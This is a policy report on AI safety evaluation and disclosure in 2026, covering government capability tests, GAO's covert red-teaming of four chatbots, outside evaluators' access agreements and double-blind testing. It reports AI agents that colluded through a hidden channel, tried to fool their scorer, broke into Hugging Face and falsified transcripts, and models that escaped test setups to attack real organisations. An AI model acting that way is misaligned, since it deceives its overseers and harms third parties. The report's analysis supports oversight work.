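CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. It called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. But Kimi scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek on one cyber benchmark and no higher on the other, and it beat both American models on SMT 2025. CAISI published these scores alongside its summary, so readers can dispute the word "modest".

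The report also covered matters that have little to do with dangerous abilities. CAISI measured how often each model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and found that Kimi's did so about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. It counted downloads too, and Kimi had far fewer than its rivals. A sceptic could object that a unit of the Commerce Department was using its testing role to promote American products. The political test did include an American model, GPT-5, and a company choosing a model might want to know about censorship. But CAISI's choice of questions matters as much as the accuracy of its findings, and that choice suited a government that wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models.

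#### An exception to the halt

The June halt was not total. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described it as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models, but on 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. The assessment came a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making it downloadable, so defenders had a short warning.

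CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and finished it in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. CAISI explained that Kimi's overall cyber score was less certain than the others because it rested on this single benchmark.

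The assessment gives only a group average for the American models, 28.5 steps, without naming them or giving their individual results. UK AISI had published named results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same network two months earlier. The testers also reported that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment has no equivalent finding for the American models' system-level safeguards because the testers had switched them off.

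Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for the difference. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but CAISI needs the developer's help to test an American model with its safeguards off, and that help usually comes with promises of confidentiality. These promises cannot explain everything, because CAISI named GPT-5 and Opus 4 in December, and in 2024 its predecessor and UK AISI jointly published whole reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the June order, a reader of CAISI's work could learn more about a Chinese model than about any American one.

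### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the power grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). All four chatbots refused some requests, but the investigators got around the safeguards each time and had what they needed in less than 12 hours.

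GAO consulted experts and visited sites to check the resulting plans, and judged them "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans had mistakes, including a proposed date with no scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers that a chatbot overlooked.

GAO finished the report in October and released it on 18 November. Its title, given in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), summarises the finding: *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The 61-page report describes the scenarios and the general course of each test. GAO withheld the prompts, the methods for getting around safeguards and the attack instructions because others might use them to repeat the experiment. It named the four chatbots but did not say which one produced which plan.

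In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, describes a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the report. He thought that saying nothing would be like "putting your head in the sand".

GAO printed several objections from the developers in its report. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so the test could not show how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without one. It also objected to comparing models tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between chatbots. It accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered measuring any gain in speed outside the scope of its work.

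The sample is too small to rank the chatbots or estimate how often their safeguards fail. Its size matters much less for GAO's main claim, because one success is enough to show that a determined user can get past the safeguards. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The test doesn't rule out that an experienced investigator could have written a similar plan in 12 hours with a search engine, in which case the chatbot added little to the danger.

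GAO's decision not to match chatbots to plans is easy to defend on the same grounds. Customers might have treated the names as a safety ranking, which four tests in two different scenarios cannot support.

OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added from their own knowledge and other sources. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators drew on both. The public cannot determine how much came from ChatGPT without the transcripts, which GAO was right not to publish. An independent expert could read them on the public's behalf, but the accounts of the report do not mention anyone outside GAO and the companies doing so.

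The companies had more information than the public did. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses, this time on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra generally refused more often. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that OpenAI found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. GAO did not independently verify this claim. All four developers said that their products had improved since the spring. This is plausible, since about seven months passed between the tests and publication, but outsiders can't check it against GAO's prompts.

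In response to the report, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in 2027, plans to devote one of the committee's first hearings to AI risks (WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026).

### The cases compared

| Part | UK AISI on Mythos Preview | UK AISI on the July incident | CAISI and UK AISI on Kimi K3 | GAO on four chatbots |
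|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access conditions | Published: network access given to the model | Published: open internet, cyber filters off | Published: US models' system safeguards off | Published: covert tests through ordinary accounts |
| Tasks | General description | General description | One public benchmark; general description of the network | Two scenarios in outline |
| Elicitation methods | Budget and number of runs, but no prompts | Conditions and the errors in the instructions | Budget and number of runs; general methods in earlier reports | Withheld |
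| Transcripts | None with the results | A sample | None with the results | Withheld; summaries only |
| Scores | Published, with each model named | Published for the two models responsible | Published for Kimi; US models averaged in the text | Outcomes published, but not matched to chatbots |
| Threshold | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| Verdict | Published, with limits | Published, with limits | Published, with limits | Published, with limits |
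| Consequence | Security advice to organisations | Changes to UK AISI's testing | None given | Developers' replies |

In the four publications, UK AISI and CAISI reported what the models could do but gave no threshold at which a government would treat a model differently. Critics of the 2026 American process particularly want to see its threshold, but the British record does not show whether publishing one would be safe. The record provides more evidence about publishing verdicts and access conditions, which UK AISI has done even for models that the public cannot use.

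### Harm and corrections

No account of these publications describes an attacker using one. This is weak evidence that they were safe, since attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas and GAO's report is very recent. The testers had also removed the material they considered most dangerous, so their record supports publishing scores, verdicts and general conditions but does not show what would happen if a government released full transcripts. One reason for caution is that a published transcript of a successful attack could help a model as well as a person. In the July incident, agents found and used instructions that another agent had left on a public website.

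Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a published result correcting a mistake. Some commentators had argued that it was not notably better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traces the disagreement to two versions of the model. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger, which became clear once UK AISI and others had tested it. UK AISI's own results fit this account. GPT-5.5 and the early version each finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and the newer version finished it in six.

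That mistake was in the public debate rather than in a government's test. There is less evidence of outsiders correcting a government tester. GAO conceded Anthropic's statistical points, but Anthropic was commenting as a company under test, and a secret process could also let the tested company comment. CAISI revised its pages on both Kimi models a few weeks after publishing them. The pages give the revision dates but don't list the changes, so a reader can't tell whether CAISI fixed a substantive error or a typo.

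Readers can question how UK AISI interprets a score of three in ten, as Willison questioned its use of the open internet. But they cannot check whether it marked the ten attempts correctly, which OpenAI could do for SWE-bench Verified, so UK AISI's results could contain many errors even if few have been corrected.

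## Evaluators outside government and how independent they are

Readers of a system card cannot check whether the developer scored its own tests correctly. An outside evaluator can sometimes check this for them, because it can read transcripts in confidence and publish only its conclusions. Its main weakness is that it needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

The field is small. Besides METR, it includes Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is working covertly against its developer. Transluce, a research lab, builds tools for analysing what AI agents do. The company Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Irregular, a security company known as Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how well models can hack.

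### How a developer arranges an outside evaluation

The developer usually starts the process and picks the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members may bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the company. The developer can ask the evaluator to confirm an assessment by its own staff, by checking how they did the work and whether their conclusions follow. It can also ask for a new assessment using independent methods, which is more likely to catch a mistake in the original approach.

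OpenAI says it prefers open-ended work. Since GPT-4, it has given outside teams early versions of its models, and it says the teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which findings customers see there.

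When an evaluator charges for its work, the developer normally pays. METR refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the models it tests.

An evaluator's independence also depends on its contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access to private information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. In September 2026 OpenAI said it favours terms that would give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator published it and allow them to request redactions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

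Giving a developer time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it is easy to defend, since the software industry has long handled security flaws this way. A developer's power to redact the evaluator's report is harder for outsiders to judge. The developer may use it to protect a training method or to hide an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell which unless the evaluator is free to say that something important is missing.

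### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

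OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the internal service they used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

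Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not just submit them, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had built no such check. The agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the aim was mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

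In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record by making it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they saw were small, but the finding matters for every evaluation that relies on transcripts, because evaluators normally check a score by reading the transcript.

#### What the investigators could see and say

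OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. After the investigators raised questions about how the company had assembled their data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, when it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had helped organise the work.

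OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators would study, from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its planned fixes. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but no independent assessment of whether OpenAI was likely to prevent a repeat. METR later argued that an investigation should trace misbehavior back to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder. METR accepted that this could take months.

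The choice of incident also matters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, the outsiders examined only one of the 80, and it was already well known.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were free to describe the general terms of the arrangement. They also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. Other evaluators could easily include such a statement, which reveals no secrets and gives readers some idea of how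 far to trust an edited document.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and it wrote in a footnote that it was conscious its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This concern affected its judgement calls while it drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. METR took no fee for the work, only model access that it valued at about $400,000 and used for its experiments. The pressure on it therefore came from the hope of being invited again, and refusing payment does not remove that pressure.

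Three people could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The report itself also warns about this, and its counts are best treated as estimates.

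An outside test of one of the models involved had given little warning of the attack. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July, the same week as the ExploitGym runs. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That finding may well be correct. Sol was only one of several models in the experiment, and OpenAI was also running a more persistent internal model. But the attack came from hundreds of agents working together, which a pre-release test of a single model can easily miss.

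### The promise of employee-level access

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes them as independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge.

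An embedded evaluator could notice things that nobody had thought to put in a contract. Developers would normally show an outsider the final test results, but an employee might also know that the team ran the test three times and reported the best attempt. But neither pledge settled who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish.

Seventeen days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI has said that it committed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could meet that commitment by hiring an auditor for a few weeks to review a few controls,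 which is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four outside groups.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert the people overseeing them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, earlier saved versions, training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
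| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and test runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training, to find faults and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

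Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. It is a sensible place to look for problems because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

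OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it insisted on and calls "meta-transparency".

Staff interviews come under a stricter rule. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule is reasonable, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or incomplete. But it will also make employees think about what happens when Apollo asks management to confirm what they said.

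Transluce has less time and less freedom. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's length as six weeks, and thezvi notes that Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. Outsiders know least about those models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

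METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire might one day sell itself to OpenAI, so it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the company. The work may still make the models safer, but customers should not treat it as an independent assessment.

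#### How far the agreements fall short

None of the four groups has the access of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them has access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. The NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) adds that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something management was hiding would therefore take a serious risk by contacting Apollo.

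The agreements also leave out a job that OpenAI itself had described. In its September document, OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether its teams had followed the conditions of its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. According to thezvi, none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A model can behave well in every test while the company ignores its own limits on how staff use the model.

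Three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently fired, went further and argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were haggling over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised access publicly. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, which reportedly fired them over how they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

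OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said assessors get the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, and a company with valuable secrets has good reason to check that an evaluator can keep them before opening its message archive. The August investigation also grew from two days to six because OpenAI kept agreeing to requests for more. If the second round of agreements in 2027 is no broader than the first, the defence will be much less convincing.

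### What an audit would have to show

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that can be used to compare these arrangements. The levels describe how much a reader can conclude from an audit. The more evidence an auditor gets independently of the company, the higher the level.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How much depends on the company's word | Status |
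|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | A lot | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information | Less | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Almost nothing, because the auditor can rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

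An auditor should get more kinds of evidence as the level rises. These include the model's inner workings, its training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records such as minutes, and interviews with staff.

In the invented cyber evaluation from earlier, an AAL-1 auditor could repeat the 200 runs and confirm that the model succeeded in 42 percent of them. An AAL-2 auditor might also look through the developer's internal results and find that its staff had reached 60 percent with a better scaffold. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to show that the developer was not concealing any such result. Computing records would help, because a large hidden experiment would still use a lot of chips.

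By this standard, METR's August investigation was probably closest to AAL-1. It used extensive private material but covered only one incident, over a period that OpenAI chose. Apollo's pilot has some features of AAL-2, such as training records and staff interviews, but it covers only one kind of risk. An AAL-2 audit would also look at information security, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions.

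Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Findings from an audit of the early version of Mythos Preview, for example, would not have applied to the stronger version that followed. They also want to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and propose standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

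Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if developers adopted its proposals. That is a good reason to look for evidence on auditing that comes from people with no stake in AI.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best such evidence comes from a 2013 study of factories in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

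The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Four economists worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants, and moved about half of them, at random, to a different system. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whose fee came from a central pool at a flat rate. Engineers then remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate work.

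Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, apparently because honest audits had made polluting riskier. The average cut was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a moderate amount, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

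Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully about the plants that researchers had assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. So the main problem in Gujarat was not the auditors' character or their ability to measure soot.

#### What transfers to AI

No one has shown that an AI evaluator falsified a result, and it would be unfair to assume that METR or Apollo behaves like a Gujarat auditor. Much of their value lies in their reputation, whereas few people outside the regulator ever read a factory's pollution audit. Still, the METR footnote describes a mild version of the same incentive, since the evaluators knew their report could affect future invitations and took that into account.

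Random assignment deals with this incentive most directly. If a central body decided which evaluator went to OpenAI next, METR would not depend on OpenAI for an invitation. But there are too few evaluators to draw from a long list, and Apollo's skill in detecting scheming cannot replace Irregular's skill in hacking. A central body could still choose between two or three qualified groups, or rotate them.

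Central payment would help with evaluation companies that charge for their work, but it would do little for METR, which already refuses fees. It could even be counterproductive if the central body relied on voluntary contributions that an unhappy developer could withdraw.

Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rescore 20 of the 200 runs in an evaluation, or repeat them on a saved copy of the model. This would cost little and would catch carelessness as well as dishonesty. It only works if the developer keeps the transcripts and lets the second evaluator read them. After the Hugging Face case, the second evaluator would also have to check that an agent hadn't altered the transcripts.

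The trial doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also had two advantages that AI evaluation lacks. Gujarat had a legal limit for soot, so anyone could tell whether a reading exceeded it, while experts still disagree about what score on a scheming test should cause alarm. The plants also had to accept an audit. AI developers mostly accept evaluation voluntarily, apart from any duties some states impose, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse it access. A government that wanted to copy the trial would probably need a law first.

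### What outsiders cannot know

Even an evaluator with perfect incentives would lack some necessary information. Outside groups do not normally see classified information about threats or the NSA's benchmark, and they cannot grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons design. If Apollo found that a model could attack a certain kind of industrial controller, it might not know that a foreign military was looking for that capability.

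Government testers have much less of an advantage in evaluating alignment. Testing whether a model deceives its developer means studying the model and its training, and secret intelligence helps little with that. Outside evaluators are therefore well placed to do this work, which the June order's cyber benchmark leaves out, and their lack of security clearances is not a reason to doubt most of it.

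Their small size is a bigger problem. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI until about March 2027, by which time the company may well have replaced the models they started with. Transluce has six weeks to judge a whole set of alignment tests. One condition of Brundage and colleagues' plan is that the number of auditors grows rapidly, but developers want to hire the same people, and Anthropic and OpenAI can pay them far more than a nonprofit can.

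### When the test itself breaks into something

Outside evaluators can also cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured cyber evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

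OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found similar cases with its models. It said weaknesses in the testers' setup, combined with more capable models, had let activity spread beyond the intended boundaries. ITPro named Irregular as the source of the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

These accidents resemble UK AISI's in July, but Irregular works for several developers at once, so its mistakes could affect most of the industry's leading models. A back-check is also less useful when developers hire the same few specialists, since two developers that both rely on Irregular's tasks and systems may get the same wrong answer for the same reason.

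Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor runs the test than when a developer tests its own model. Anthropic supplied the models and would normally have reduced their safeguards at the testers' request, while the contractor would have been expected to ensure that the "company" under attack was a simulation. The organisations the models broke into had no contract with either. A sensible agreement would say who monitors the network during a test, who can stop the test, and who must warn victims and how soon. The duty to warn victims is the most important of these, since Anthropic's public disclosure came about three months after the earliest incidents.

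Security is therefore the strongest reason for developers to be selective about evaluators, ahead of protecting trade secrets. A group that wants an unrestricted hacking model should have to show that it can contain one. At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations, so the accidents reduced outside testing of the ability that governments worry about most.

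## Ways to test and report without revealing everything

A developer that fears losing its model and a tester that fears losing its questions both have good reason not to share them. Some techniques let the two run a test without either handing over everything. Others let readers check part of a result they can't see in full. The simplest techniques need only good record-keeping, but the most ambitious need special chips and are barely past the pilot stage.

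### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks into a score. The design explains what the benchmark measures and gives evidence that it does so. They want builders to create hybrid benchmarks by keeping the content private and publishing the design.

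The College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance exam in the United States, keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST similarly keeps the images it uses to test face recognition software secret but publishes its protocols and each product's error rates.

An agency could build a hybrid cyber test by writing several hundred tasks, publishing a description of the skills they cover with a few samples, and running each new model on a hidden selection. Readers could interpret the score but not reproduce it. AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, uses this approach on a large scale. It has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* by MLCommons, the consortium that runs it.

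A private set also helps detect leaks. If a model does much better on published questions than on hidden ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the published ones in training. GPT-4 once solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

Keeping test questions hidden takes continued effort, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question in full and could store them all. Truong and colleagues therefore want test builders to keep replacing the questions. Some researchers would rather publish everything and write new questions as the old ones leak. That may work for mathematics, but it would be reckless for tasks that contain working attacks.

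Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent other kinds of gaming. On Chatbot Arena, where users write the prompts and vote on the answers, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of one model and published only the strongest. A hybrid benchmark should therefore limit how many versions a developer may enter, or publish every result. A benchmark's builder may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI runs a leaderboard with hidden questions and also sells training data to developers, and outsiders can't check whether that data resembles the questions.

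Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds, among other content, because developers might train for the test. That concern doesn't settle whether a government should hide the level at which it restricts a model, because that level is a policy as well as part of a test.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the underlying conflict formally. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P_E be the evaluator's private information and R_M the information the owner requires. If these also overlap, the problem is mutual.

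The owner's weights and training data belong in P_M, and evaluators often want some access to them. The owner may also require access to something the evaluator wants to hide. It doesn't need to read the questions, but it wants to know that the testers are staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch what they type.

Most outside testing now runs through the developer's own servers, where the developer can easily watch it, and the tester usually can't verify a promise not to keep records. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected an official emissions test partly from the position of the steering wheel and changed how the car ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need software to detect one.

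Hiding test methods from the developer can also make a test worse. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if they then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. Spending time this way is reasonable in a long audit but harder to justify in a three-week test.

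They suggest three ways to protect both sides: a neutral intermediary that sees everything, secure hardware, and cryptography. An intermediary needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust it, and it would become an attractive target for thieves.

CAISI has begun to study the technical options. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its owners don't want to share. The agreement covers tests in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement gave no results, and less than three months later officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

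### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and a tester can use one together:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and any grading code.
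2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both sides ask the chip for a signed hash of the software. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint for a file. The signature shows that the hash came from a genuine chip, and each side checks that it matches the software it expected.
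4. Each side uploads its files through an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, used this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class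 AI model*.

This was an advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. An enclave controls who can see the inputs, but people still have to decide who sees the result. In this case, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, so the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini was.

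#### What the parties still had to trust

An enclave's protection depends on the chip maker keeping its keys secret and not colluding with the company that operates the machine. In the pilot, Google owned the model and operated the cloud. Its services also signed and verified the report AVERI used to identify the running software. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and the team couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its hash.

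AVERI knew about the gap in the code review and accepted the setup. It still had better protection than a promise not to keep records would have given, but it relied on Google more than the full design would require. Using another company's cloud and verification service would reduce that dependence.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 percent, a figure taken from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot ran on one graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which the team has not yet tried.

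A cyber evaluation would be harder still. AILuminate sends a prompt and records a response, but a hacking test may let a model run commands on a simulated network for hours. The network would have to run inside the enclave or connect to it, and every connection is another place where data could escape. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for cyber and government tests, but the pilot didn't include one of these harder cases.

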